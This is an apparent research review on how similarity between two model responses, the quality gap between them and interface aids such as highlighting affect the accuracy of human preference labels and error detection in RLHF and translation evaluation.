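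Gebreegziabher and colleagues call Positional Diction Clustering a structure-mapping engine, but it matches sentences by wording and position, whereas structure-mapping theory prioritises connected relations. DxHF's links depend on meaning, so they could connect "The stop took 20 min" to "The train stood for 20 of those minutes". They might still fail to connect the mistaken addition to its counterpart, because that requires understanding what each step does in the solution. *Evalet* (2025) comes closer by extracting the functions that fragments of many outputs serve under a given criterion. For the train question, such a tool would need to recognise "accounts for the stop" as a function in both answers.

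### Comparing groups instead of pairs

An interface can also let people compare more than two outputs at once. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this on videos of simulated robots in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their software sorts the robots' behaviours into clusters, and a person picks two groups from these and says which is better. If the groups contain m and n behaviours, the software records max(m, n) preferences between individual behaviours, so one judgement on two groups of eight produces eight preferences.

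Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning judged how well a one-legged robot moved to the right, spending 21 minutes with an interface for comparing pairs and 21 minutes with one for comparing groups. The researchers checked the labels against the robot's true reward, which they knew. People produced 86.7% more labels with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the group labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Nine of the ten produced more labels with groups, but part of the increase comes from the software drawing several labels from one judgement about groups. One mistake can therefore also create several wrong labels.

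In a separate simulation, robots trained on interactive group comparisons earned 69.34% higher normalised rewards than those trained on ordinary pairs. The simulated rater used the true rewards to find suitable groups, which a real rater could not do. When each method supplied the same number of preferences, the advantage over pairs was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08), and robots trained on groups chosen by an algorithm did worse than those trained on pairs (p = 0.04). The results therefore depended on which behaviours were compared, even with an interface for comparing groups.

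The method may not transfer easily to text. A viewer can see within seconds that several robots have fallen over, but has to read several train solutions to find that they all add the stop. Participants found the group interface harder to use and more mentally demanding, and Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their design would scale to language models.

### Errors in text that the interface fades

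Highlighting some words makes others less noticeable. When Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked people to think aloud, participants generally skipped the grey text and read out the new words. This was sensible because they had already read the grey words in the original sentence. Skipping grey text would be riskier for a rater who saw two long responses for the first time with their shared passages already faded. If both train answers added the stop in the same words, the error would be in the grey text.

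Highlighting's effect on error detection would depend on how often the two responses share errors. Suppose raters notice half of all errors without highlighting. With it, they notice 80% of errors that appear in only one response but just 20% of shared errors. Suppose also that when both responses are wrong, they make the same mistake. If 20% of responses are wrong, as in the earlier example, and errors are independent, 11% of faulty pairs (those with at least one wrong response) would have a shared error. Highlighting would then raise the share of faulty pairs in which raters notice the error from 50% to 73%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, 43% of faulty pairs would have a shared error, and highlighting would raise detection only to 54%. These detection rates are invented. None of the studies of highlighting planted errors in faded text and counted how many people found them.

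Highlighting the differences between two responses could improve label accuracy even if it made raters miss more shared errors, because an error in both responses usually doesn't decide which one is better. A developer who looked only at preference labels would then see the improved accuracy but not the additional missed errors.

DxHF creates a different risk because it fades claims that are less relevant to the question, whether or not both responses contain them. It might fade an invented remark about the train's average speed because nobody asked about speed. MOCHA has more trouble with omissions, because it colours only words in the new sentence and so can't highlight a deleted word. Gebreegziabher and colleagues recognise that differences without a counterpart can carry important information, and suggest that future research should test how these differences affect people's decisions.

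Software could highlight suspected errors instead of differences, which would draw attention to mistakes that appear in both responses. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested error highlights with 42 professionals correcting machine translations. How well the highlights worked depended on the subject matter, the language and the editor's speed. Highlights made by people and by software differed only modestly in their effects, so marking errors more accurately may not help raters much more.

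A simpler safeguard is to show the help after the rater makes a first judgement. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or left out something necessary, then chose a response and explained why. The interface showed an AI-written comparison only after they had submitted all this, so that it would not anchor their initial judgement. The software also warned raters about contradictions, such as preferring the only response they had marked as leaking information. For the train question, a rater could mark both answers as wrong before any shared text turned grey, but they would have to make that first judgement without help lining up the two responses.

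## Does similarity or the quality gap decide accuracy?

People who favour similar pairs and people who favour dissimilar ones could both be right, because similarity can affect accuracy in two opposite ways. Similar responses are usually closer in quality, so it is harder to tell which is better. But a rater who misjudges a passage that appears in both responses will often misjudge it the same way twice, and the mistakes then cancel out. Whether similar pairs get more accurate labels depends on which effect is larger. The law of comparative judgement, a formula that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927, provides a way to compare the two effects.

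### Thurstone's law

Thurstone assumed that a person who judges the same thing repeatedly will not always form the same impression of it. Suppose two responses have true qualities q₁ and q₂, and the one with quality q₁ is better. A rater's impressions of them are

X₁ = q₁ + e₁ and X₂ = q₂ + e₂.

The errors e₁ and e₂ average zero and follow bell curves with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. (This σ has nothing to do with the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.) The rater picks whichever response makes the stronger impression, so the label is correct when X₁ − X₂ is above zero. On average, X₁ − X₂ equals the quality gap, Δ = q₁ − q₂. Its variance is

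σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂,

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. The square root of this variance is the noise in the comparison. Dividing the gap by the noise gives

P(correct label) = Φ(Δ / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If the noise were the same for every pair, accuracy would depend only on the quality gap, and Thurstone's model would give almost the same predictions as the Bradley–Terry formula. Their predictions differ when errors are more strongly correlated for some pairs than for others.

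### Why similar responses should have correlated errors

If a rater slightly misjudges each of a response's ten passages, and each mistake adds 0.1 to the variance, σ is 1. If eight of those passages also appear in the other response, and the rater misjudges them the same way both times, those errors cancel and ρ is 0.8. Only the two remaining passages in each response add noise to the comparison.

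A rater can also make the same error on two responses with different text. A rater who is too easily impressed by step-by-step working will overrate any two answers that set out their steps, so the error cancels when the answers are compared. A rater's leniency also cancels when one person scores both responses. But a lapse of attention halfway through one response affects only that response, even if the two texts are very similar.

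The table shows the predicted accuracy when both standard deviations are 1.

| Quality gap | Correlation of errors (ρ) | Noise in the comparison | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.41 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.41 | 56% |

Replacing a dissimilar pair with a similar one raises accuracy from 64% to 79% if the quality gap stays at 0.5. If the gap falls to 0.2, accuracy is 62%, slightly lower than before the replacement. The replacement improves accuracy only if the gap stays above about 0.22.

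More generally, when the standard deviations are equal and the dissimilar pair has uncorrelated errors, raters label the similar pair more accurately if its quality gap is more than √(1 − ρ) times the dissimilar pair's. This threshold is 71% of the dissimilar pair's gap if ρ is 0.5, 45% if ρ is 0.8 and 22% if ρ is 0.95.

The faulty train answer and its near-copy with a minus sign still have the full quality gap between a wrong answer and a right one, so by this formula they should be easier to compare than the faulty answer and the one that counts from hour to hour. Two correct answers that differ only in whether they say "the train moved" or "it was moving" have no quality gap, so correlation can't help a rater choose between them. Most similar pairs fall between these cases. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs by similarity without holding the quality gap constant, so their results can't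 separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the gap.

### Comparisons with the same gap

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an experiment, reported by Tversky and Russo in 1969, that held the quality gap constant. Prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger rectangle, by area, from each of many pairs. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each half the time when the two were paired. A third rectangle was slightly larger than both. The inmates correctly picked it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, and 67% of the time over the one whose shape differed more.

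The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, so it can't explain the 18-point difference in accuracy. The Bradley–Terry formula can't reproduce this pattern, because it would give the two rectangles of equal area the same reward and predict that the larger one beats both equally often. If people's errors were uncorrelated for the dissimilar shapes, Thurstone's formula gives an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.82 for the similar ones. At that correlation, the difference in area could shrink to 42% of its size before the similar shapes became as hard to compare as the dissimilar ones. However, these figures come from three rectangles, and estimating an area is far simpler than judging an argument.

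An old example illustrates the same point about preferences. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle is too small an improvement to settle the choice, yet the child would immediately choose a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one.

He and Natenzon study a family of models, called moderate utility, that allows for such cases:

P(i preferred to j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j)).

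Here u is the value of an option, d is a distance that measures how different two options are, and F turns the ratio into a probability. Thurstone's law belongs to this family, and its distance is the noise in the comparison.

He and Natenzon prove that choices fit the formula exactly when they obey a rule called moderate transitivity. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Models based only on the gap predict that they will prefer A to C more than 80% of the time. Moderate transitivity requires only that they do so more than 60% of the time, because A and C may be harder to compare. He and Natenzon take an example from a study of 21 students by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, who adjusted a safe lottery and a risky one until each student found them about equally attractive. When a third lottery was clearly better than the safe one, students chose it over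 the safe one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78%.

The formula still limits how hard a comparison can be. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that if A is easy to compare with B, and B with C, then comparing A with C can't be arbitrarily difficult. A weaker model drops this requirement. It might be needed for AI responses if, for example, B shares its steps with A and its layout with C, but A and C share nothing that a rater can use.

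### Phone plans with a right answer

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, provide the largest test of whether similarity matters once the gap is fixed. They predict that a comparison gets easier as this ratio rises:

|value of x − value of y| / (sum of the differences in value on each feature).

Suppose a customer uses 10 GB of data a month. Plan A costs $10 a month plus $4 per GB, or $50 in total. Plan B costs $10 plus $3 per GB, and plan C costs $30 plus $1 per GB, so both come to $40, which is $10 less than A. The ratio is this $10 difference divided by the sum of the differences in fees and data charges. B has the same fee as A and costs $10 less for data, so its ratio is 10/10, or 1. C costs $20 more in fees and $30 less for data, so its ratio is 10/50, or 0.2. Shubatt and Yang would expect people to make more mistakes when comparing C with A than when comparing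 B with A.

The researchers tested this on 662 pairs of phone plans with two to four features each. Participants chose plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and could earn a bonus based on the money they saved, so every question had a right answer. Each person made 50 choices, and 10 of the questions came up again to measure how often people changed their minds.

When one plan was better on nearly every feature, people gave inconsistent answers about 5% of the time. At the lowest ratios, the rate was more than four times as high. People also made more errors, took longer and felt less certain when the ratio was low. Controlling for the difference in total cost did not change any of these relationships, so small cost differences alone do not explain why some questions were harder.

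Other choices followed the same pattern. On 1,097 questions about payments at different dates, inconsistency again rose about fourfold, from 5% to about 20%. On nearly 10,000 questions about lotteries, it rose from 16% to almost 30%. The researchers had to estimate how much people valued each option in these two tests, so the phone plans give cleaner evidence. The model explained 36% of the variation in people's choices across the phone-plan questions, about 70% of what much more flexible statistical models could predict.

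The results suggest that offsetting differences cause more difficulty than dissimilarity itself. If one option is at least as good on every feature, the ratio is 1 however many features differ. Raters should therefore find it easy to recognise the better response when it is more accurate, clearer and better organised than the other, even if the two share no text. The comparison is more difficult when one response is more accurate but harder to follow.

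Shubatt and Yang also count a difference only as far as it affects value, so a change of wording that makes a response neither better nor worse adds nothing to their measure of distance. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about surface similarity, except where raters give undeserved weight to wording or layout. The phone plans also had at most four features, all with prices attached, whereas a rater of long responses first has to find the features and decide how much each one matters.

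### Recognising a picture next to its lookalike

Memory experiments separate the gap from the noise in a different way. In a 1981 study by Endel Tulving, people looked at halves of pictures of landscapes and buildings. Later they saw two halves at a time and picked the one they had seen before. The wrong option could be the other half of the same picture, the unseen half of a different picture they had studied, or half of a picture that was entirely new. Hanczakowski, Butowska and colleagues (2021) report the results of his first experiment in *The dissociations of confidence from accuracy in forced-choice recognition judgments*:

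| Wrong option | Accuracy, compared with the lowest | Confidence when correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen half of a different studied picture | lowest | higher |
| Other half of the same picture | 6 points higher | lower |
| Half of a new picture | 19 points higher | higher |

When both options are halves of studied pictures, both feel familiar, so the gap in familiarity between the right option and the wrong one is small. People did better when the two halves came from the same picture, as Thurstone's formula predicts if the errors in judging them were correlated. They did better still when the wrong option came from a new picture, which was dissimilar to the right option but also much less familiar, so the gap was wide. A developer choosing pairs faces the same trade-off between similar responses and a wide quality gap.

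Rollins, Khuu and Bennett (2024) found the same advantage for similar pictures in *Event-related potentials during encoding coincide with subsequent forced-choice mnemonic discrimination*. In each of two rounds, 43 adults saw 144 pictures of objects and then picked out the ones they had seen. Each wrong option resembled either the right one or a different picture from the same round. The researchers matched how closely the lookalikes resembled their originals, so that neither kind of wrong option would be more tempting. People were more accurate when the wrong option resembled the right one (p < 0.001), and answered in 2.1 seconds on average instead of 2.4.

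MINERVA 2, Douglas Hintzman's 1980s model of memory, helps explain why. In this model, memory keeps a separate trace of each picture, and a picture feels familiar if it matches those traces well. Suppose someone studied a picture of a clock closely but barely glanced at an apple. A different clock may then feel more familiar than the apple they saw. If the wrong option is another apple, however, the quick glance weakens the match for both options, so it does less to favour the wrong one.

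Rollins and colleagues looked for this unequal attention by recording brain activity while people studied the pictures. When someone later chose the lookalike of a different object, their brain had usually responded more strongly to that object's original than to the correct picture. This difference appeared in only one of the four time windows they examined, so the evidence is modest. But earlier eye-tracking studies also found that people looked more at the wrong object's original before making such errors.

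Errors can cancel only if people see the options together. *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences* notes that younger and older adults falsely recognise considerably fewer lookalikes when they see each one next to its original than when they judge pictures individually. Raters can look back at both responses, so memory matters less than in these experiments. It may still matter when responses are long, because the rater has to remember the first while reading the second.

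### Accurate labels that feel uncertain

In Tulving's experiment, people were more accurate with two halves of the same picture but less confident in their correct answers. Thurstone's formula can explain this if confidence depends on how far apart the two impressions are. Correlated errors keep the impressions close together, so people rate the better option higher more often, but by a smaller margin.

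Hanczakowski and colleagues add that people seem to base their confidence mainly on how good the chosen option looks and largely ignore the evidence for the other one. They describe an experiment in which people had to pick a studied word from a pair. People were more confident when they had studied both words than when they had studied only one, even though there was no single right answer when they had studied both. Raters might likewise feel confident choosing between two convincing responses that are equally good.

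This complicates filtering labels by confidence. If the data mix similar and dissimilar pairs, discarding the least confident labels could remove accurate labels from similar pairs and keep less accurate ones from dissimilar pairs. Gill and Bramley's examiners were right more often when they felt confident, so a developer might still reasonably filter by confidence, and could reduce this risk by comparing confidence only among pairs that are about equally similar. In *Confidence-Accuracy Dissociations in Forced-Choice Recognition*, Odyniec, Zawadzka and Hanczakowski describe an experiment that repeated Tulving's over several rounds to see whether people's confidence changes as they gain experience of the test.

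### When overlap doesn't help

Similar options improved accuracy with pictures but not with pairs of words. Hanczakowski and colleagues had 44 people study word pairs and then tell an original pair from a false one made of words from two different pairs. Someone who had studied "river–lamp" might see it next to "river–spoon", which shares a word with it, or next to "cloud–spoon", which doesn't. People were right 76% of the time when the options shared a word and 78% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.115). In 1993, Clark, Hori and Callan tested the same idea with three options at a time and found that people were reliably less accurate when the options overlapped.

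Clark and his colleagues suggested that options with more distinct words give people more chances to remember something useful. For example, someone who recalls that "cloud" was paired with "button" can reject "cloud–spoon". When both options contain "river", there is one fewer distinct word to prompt a memory.

A dissimilar response can also contain information that helps a rater judge it. The answer that counts from hour to hour says that the train "stood for 20 of those 155 minutes", which explains why the stop should be subtracted from the total, while the near-copy only shows a minus sign. In Thurstone's formula, such information would reduce σ₁ and σ₂ instead of raising ρ. If it cut both from 1 to 0.45, the dissimilar pair would be as easy to judge as a similar pair with the same gap and a correlation of 0.8.

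Of these results, only Gill and Bramley's come from people judging long pieces of writing. They found no effect of similarity on accuracy with history essays, but their test was crude.

### What long responses could change

Thurstone's formula assumes that the rater reads the part that makes one response better. In two near-identical 800-word responses, that part may be a single sentence, and a rater who thinks they have already read the text may skim past it. A rater who misses it has to guess, which pulls accuracy towards 50%.

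In the example with a gap of 0.5, raters judge the similar pair with 79% accuracy if they always notice the difference. If they missed it 17% of the time, as students did in Lovett and colleagues' same-or-different task, accuracy would be 74%. It would fall to the dissimilar pair's 64% only if raters missed the difference slightly more than half the time. That seems unlikely for a short train solution but quite possible for a long report.

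Raters may also choose how much effort to put into each pair. Shubatt and Yang treat the difficulty of a comparison as fixed and don't model how much information people choose to gather. A rater might read two near-copies less carefully because little seems to depend on the choice, or more carefully because the answer isn't obvious. The effect of similarity could then change with pay, time limits and instructions.

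A consistent bias cancels only if it affects both responses equally, as when a rater overvalues headings and both responses have the same ones. Suppose the rater overvalues headings by 1 point and only the worse response has them. If that response is truly 0.5 points worse, it will seem 0.5 points better on average. Accuracy is then 36% when the errors are uncorrelated and 21% when ρ is 0.8, because correlated errors add less noise to the comparison and the rater follows the bias more reliably.

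Similar pairs prevent much of the error caused by raters' biases about length or layout, since similar responses tend to match on both. They don't help when a rater misunderstands the one thing that differs, for example by believing that stops count as moving time.

### An experiment that varies both

To find out how much each effect matters for model responses, researchers would need to vary the quality gap and the similarity independently. They could take questions with known answers and write several responses to each. For the train question, they could pair the faulty answer with each of three correct ones: the near-copy, a reworded answer with the same steps, and the answer that counts from hour to hour. A fourth correct answer could use a different method but keep as much of the faulty answer's wording and layout as possible, which would separate surface similarity from structural similarity.

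The quality gap also needs at least three sizes. With a wide gap, one response would reach the wrong answer. With a narrow gap, both would be correct, but one would leave out a step that some readers need. With no gap, both would be equally good. Experts who had not seen the pairs would score each response on its own to check that, for example, the near-copy and the hour-by-hour answer are equally good. Without this check, a difference in accuracy between similar and dissimilar pairs might only reflect a difference in quality.

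Each rater would see only one pair per question, because reading a correct solution to the train problem would give away the answer for the other pairs. The left-right order would be random. Besides the label, researchers would record the rater's confidence, the time taken and any errors the rater could point to. If raters had to uncover the text with a mouse, as in de Langis and colleagues' study, researchers could also see whether they reached the sentence that mattered.

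The explanations predict different results:

| What affects accuracy | What the experiment would find |
|---|---|
| The quality gap alone | Equal accuracy for similar and dissimilar pairs at every gap |
| Correlated errors | Higher accuracy for similar pairs whenever there is a gap |
| Skimming | Mistakes on similar pairs even when the gap is very wide |
| Unequal bias | A consistent favourite in pairs with no gap |

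More than one of these could be true. If both standard deviations were 1, and the correlation were 0 for dissimilar pairs and 0.8 for similar ones, raters would be more accurate on similar pairs by 15 percentage points at a gap of 0.5, 18 points at a gap of 1 and 8 points at a gap of 2. The benefit would be smaller at a gap of 2 because raters would get most dissimilar pairs right too. An experiment that used only very wide gaps could therefore miss most of the benefit of similarity.

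Researchers would need about 145 independent labels for each kind of pair to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 64% and 79% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. A difference between 64% and 69% would require about 1,400. Labels for the same question are not independent, so the study would also need many questions. The ten pairs in the DxHF experiment would be far too few.

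Researchers might instead try to estimate both effects from existing preference data. In later work, He and Natenzon (2024) prove that, under certain assumptions, choices alone can separate how much better one option is from how different in kind the two options are. Their proof applies to options described by a list of measured attributes. There is no agreed list for model responses, so pairs written to separate the two effects would give a more direct answer.

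A developer would still need to know how quickly the quality gap shrinks as the responses that models produce become more similar. Experts could score a random sample of responses one at a time, and researchers could then calculate the average gap for pairs at each level of similarity. For example, ρ might be 0.8 in the experiment for responses with the same steps. Raters would then label such pairs more accurately than dissimilar pairs if the similar pairs kept 60% of the usual gap, but less accurately if they kept only 30%.

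## Does side-by-side comparison help raters find errors, and which ones?

Preference labels don't show whether a rater found an error, so testing whether comparison improves error detection requires raters to mark the errors, as translation evaluators already do. The closest existing test is *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), in which professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time and in two side by side. Some of the pairs shared much more wording than others.

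### The same translations in three formats

The texts were news translations from a 2023 competition between translation systems. They came in segments of one or more sentences, 377 from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German. Three translators judged each segment, and the same three did so in every format:

- In pointwise marking, they saw one translation next to the source text and gave each error a category and a severity.
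- In side-by-side marking, they did the same for two translations on one screen.
- In side-by-side choice, they marked no errors and only said which translation was better, or that the two were about the same.

The marking system is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A major error, which changes the meaning significantly, adds 5 points to a translation's score, and most minor errors add 1. The translation with fewer points counts as preferred, so the researchers could calculate agreement the same way for all three formats.

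Comparing every system with every other would have cost too much, so the researchers chose five pairs of systems for each language pair. The two systems in each pair were about equally good according to an automatic quality metric. One pair was the two top-ranked systems. Similarity was measured with cross-BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share. Two of the other pairs had high text similarity (cross-BLEU between 52 and 62), and two had lower similarity (between 31 and 44).

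Cross-BLEU measures surface similarity. All the pairs had high structural similarity, because both translations rendered the same sentences in the same order. A translator therefore always knew which passages to compare, and could check both against the source. Every pair was easier to line up than the faulty train answer and the correct one that counts from hour to hour.

### Agreement by format and similarity

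The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each format. The Chinese-English figures come from 220 segments, because the researchers excluded the work of one translator who had marked far more errors than the others.

| Pairs | Pointwise marking | Side-by-side marking | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English: all | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Top two systems | 0.156 | 0.241 | 0.206 |
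| Similar | 0.212 | 0.229 | 0.248 |
| Less similar | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.234 |
| English-German: all | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Top two systems | 0.115 | 0.264 | 0.160 |
| Similar | 0.282 | 0.424 | 0.219 |
| Less similar | 0.221 | 0.295 | 0.264 |

When translators marked errors in two translations at once instead of one, their agreement (alpha) improved more where the two translations shared more wording, as people who favour similar pairs would expect. In Chinese-English, alpha rose by 0.017 for the similar pairs and fell by 0.001 for the less similar ones. In English-German, it rose by 0.143 for the similar pairs and 0.073 for the less similar ones. The top two systems also produced similar translations, with a cross-BLEU of 62 in Chinese-English and 53 in English-German, and their alpha rose by 0.085 and 0.149 respectively.

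This is weak evidence, because each of these figures comes from only one or two pairs of systems. The same pattern didn't appear when translators only chose the better of two translations side by side. They agreed slightly more on similar pairs in Chinese-English and slightly less in English-German. Song and colleagues see no clear correlation between agreement and text similarity.

The paired systems were also less well matched in quality than the automatic metric had suggested. By the translators' pointwise marks, the two systems differed significantly in all four of the less similar pairs, but in only one of the four similar pairs. In Chinese-English, their average scores were 0.02 apart in each similar pair, and 0.46 and 0.30 apart in the less similar ones. So the quality gap widened as similarity fell, the same problem that makes Zhang and colleagues' results on dissimilar pairs hard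 to interpret. When the translators simply chose the better translation, they agreed about equally often on both kinds of Chinese-English pair, although a wider gap should make agreement easier. Similarity may have made up for the narrower gap, as it would if the translators' errors in judging similar texts were correlated, but two pairs of systems can't establish that.

Side-by-side comparison sometimes revealed differences that pointwise marking did not. For both pairs of similar Chinese-English systems, translators clearly favoured one system in direct comparison (p < 0.001), although their pointwise marks showed no significant difference (p = 0.277 and 0.213). For one pair of similar English-German systems, however, pointwise marks favoured one system (p = 0.029), while direct choices slightly favoured the other (p = 0.258).

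The benefit of side-by-side marking also depended on segment length. For the shortest third of the Chinese-English segments, which averaged 13 words, alpha was 0.218 with pointwise marking and 0.315 with side-by-side marking. For the longest third, which averaged 53 words, alpha was lower with side-by-side marking (0.171) than with pointwise marking (0.202). In English-German, side-by-side marking still helped with the longest segments, which averaged 129 words, but only about a third as much as with the shortest. Many model responses are several hundred words long, so the gains for short segments may not carry over to them.

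### Errors in both translations

If both train answers contain "2 h 35 min + 20 min", a rater who marks the plus sign in one should also mark it in the other. Song and colleagues measured how often translators were consistent in this way. They used software to align the words of two translations and find the marked errors in passages that both contained, then calculated how often the translator had marked the same words in both.

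| Consistency in marking shared errors | Pointwise marking | Side-by-side marking |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English: systems paired on screen | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| Chinese-English: other systems | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| English-German: systems paired on screen | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| English-German: other systems | 45.6% | 63.5% |

Translators never saw the translations in the rows for other systems side by side, so they couldn't copy a mark from one to the other. Consistency still rose for these systems, by 20 points in Chinese-English and 18 in English-German. If it would have risen equally for the paired systems anyway, having both translations on one screen accounts for only 21 and 16 points of their improvement. Song and colleagues suggest that side-by-side work sharpens a translator's standards in general. The rest of the improvement could also come from greater familiarity with the texts or from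 changes in how the translators worked, since the pointwise marks date from 2023 and the side-by-side marks from 2024.

Consistency can rise without translators finding more errors, because the measure leaves out any error they missed in both texts. Suppose two translations share 100 errors. A translator who reads them separately marks 18 in both, 49 in only one, and misses the other 33 in both. Consistency is 18 out of 67, or 27%. Reading them side by side, the same translator copies 27 of the 49 single marks to the other text. Consistency rises to 45 out of 67, or 67%, although the translator still misses the same 33 errors.

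Copying a mark across can still make a preference more accurate. If two translations share a major error and the translator marks it in only one, that translation is wrongly scored 5 points worse. Fewer such slips should produce more ties, and ties were more common with side-by-side marking than with pointwise marking (16.6% versus 7.4% in Chinese-English, and 11.5% versus 6.9% in English-German). They were most common with side-by-side choice (18.6% and 16.2%), perhaps because its five-point scale is too coarse to show small differences.

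A preference label can't record an error that both responses share. If a developer wants side-by-side comparison to find these errors, raters need to mark them as well as choose the better response.

### New errors or a second look?

Song and colleagues also report that translators marked more major accuracy errors, such as mistranslations, when they compared Chinese-English translations side by side. Part of this increase came from translators relabelling errors they had earlier classed as style or terminology. But the researchers also reviewed 50 segments from the system with the largest increase and found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked in the pointwise format. They suggest that comparison makes an error stand out when only one translation contains it. In English-German, the mix of errors hardly changed.

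The total number of marks did not clearly rise. The average per translator fell from 2,936 to 2,642 in Chinese-English (including the translator whose work the researchers later excluded) and rose from 900 to 946 in English-German. If translators marked new errors but no more errors overall, they must have dropped some of their earlier marks. The researchers had no answer key to show which marks were right.

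Translators might also find new errors simply because they are reading the text again. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested a second look without any comparison. Professional translators reviewed finished sets of error marks on news translations from the same 2023 competition, one translation at a time. They could delete, change or add marks, and they did not know who had made the original set.

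| Marks as a share of the original number | Chinese-English | English-German |
|---|---|---|
| Own work: deleted | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Own work: added | 30.1% | 41.0% |
| Another translator's work: deleted | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| Another translator's work: added | 59.2% | 54.6% |

Translators who reviewed their own error marks ended up with 19% more marks in Chinese-English and 31% more in English-German, even though they saw no second translation. Agreement on which translation of a segment was better also rose when both sides of the comparison had been reviewed, by about 4 percentage points in Chinese-English and 7 to 9 in English-German. Reading a translation a second time could therefore explain some of the higher agreement in Song and colleagues' side-by-side formats.

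Riley and colleagues planted false error marks by labelling random words as major errors. Translators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-English and 24.8% in English-German. One translator kept 78.8% of them.

Riley and colleagues' translators built on existing marks on the second reading, whereas Song and colleagues' translators started afresh in each format. This difference affects whether a second reading raises the error count. Suppose a translator notices each error with probability p on any reading, independently of other readings. Reviewing their own marks would then add, on average, 1 − p new marks for each original one, so the 30.1% added in Chinese-English would imply that p is about 0.70. If the same translator started afresh, they would find as many errors as before on average, but about 30% of them would be new.

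In Chinese-English, Song and colleagues found that translators marked new errors in the side-by-side format but did not mark more errors in total, so the new errors may have come from reading the text again rather than from comparison. To find out, someone would also need to count the errors that translators marked the first time but missed in the side-by-side format. A repeat reading is a weaker explanation for the shift towards major accuracy errors, because there is no obvious reason it would favour one category. That shift is the study's best evidence that comparison itself changed what translators noticed, but it appeared in only one of the two languages.

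### One to four translations on a screen

A newer experiment avoids the problem of repeated texts. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators judge Japanese translations of 97 English segments, produced by nine AI systems and a human. The screen showed one, two, three or four translations at a time. Each translator saw all the translations of a document, but in only one of these formats. The translators marked major and minor errors and scored every translation from 0 to 100.

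| Translations on screen | Errors marked per segment | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two translators' scores | Average gap when one translator scored the same text twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, translators marked the most errors when they saw a single translation, and about a third fewer when they saw two. The researchers had expected that finding a mistake in one translation would help people find mistakes in another. The translators also gave scores 5 to 11 points higher for each of the ten sources when they saw two translations. They may have missed more errors, or stopped marking harmless wording as wrong once they saw another acceptable version. Without an answer key, the results fit either explanation. The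 translators also spent 29% less time on each segment when they saw two, so they may have looked less closely.

The researchers recommend showing three translations at once, because translators worked fastest and agreed with one another most in that condition. The results for two translations are more relevant to preference labelling. Translators who saw two agreed with one another slightly more than when they saw one, but were less consistent with themselves.

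Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether similarity between the translations on a screen affected the scores. They reasoned that a translator who finds an error in one text will know what to look for in a similar one, so a translation should score lower next to similar translations than next to dissimilar ones. They measured similarity by character overlap and compared scores for the same system's translations on different screens. On average, scores next to more similar translations were between 0.4 points higher and 1.1 points lower, a negligible difference on a 100-point scale. This suggests that surface similarity has little effect on overall scores, but it could still affect the number of errors found. For example, translators might notice more of the errors that only one translation contains and fewer of those that both share, and these effects could cancel out in the scores.

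### Errors of reasoning

MQM covers mistranslations, omissions, grammar, style and terminology. It has no category for a conclusion that doesn't follow, because a translator is supposed to translate an argument faithfully even if it is unsound. The translation studies therefore can't show whether comparison helps raters find relational errors. Several recent studies have measured how well people find faulty reasoning in model responses, but they showed people one response at a time.

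In the largest study, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 crowd workers read a model's moral judgement of a situation shown in a picture and a short text. Each worker saw one judgement, with the reasoning behind it, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had taken sound reasoning and planted one of three kinds of error in some of it. Omissions left out a necessary premise or step, contradictions negated an earlier claim or drew a conclusion that the earlier steps did not support, and hallucinations added an invented detail.

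| Planted error | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Omission | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% |

Some workers reported errors even in sound reasoning, so the raw figures overstate how often workers noticed real errors. A rough correction is (h − f) / (1 − f), where h is the share of workers who report an error when there is one and f is the share who report an error when there is none. By this estimate, workers noticed about 28% of omissions, 63% of contradictions and 60% of hallucinations.

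Workers found contradictions, which are relational errors, about as often as invented details, which are usually local. They had much more trouble with omissions, which leave nothing in the text to notice. The result may not extend to every relational error, since a contradiction involves two conflicting statements in the text. The faulty train answer has no such conflict, so a rater can only find the misplaced plus sign by thinking about what the question asks.

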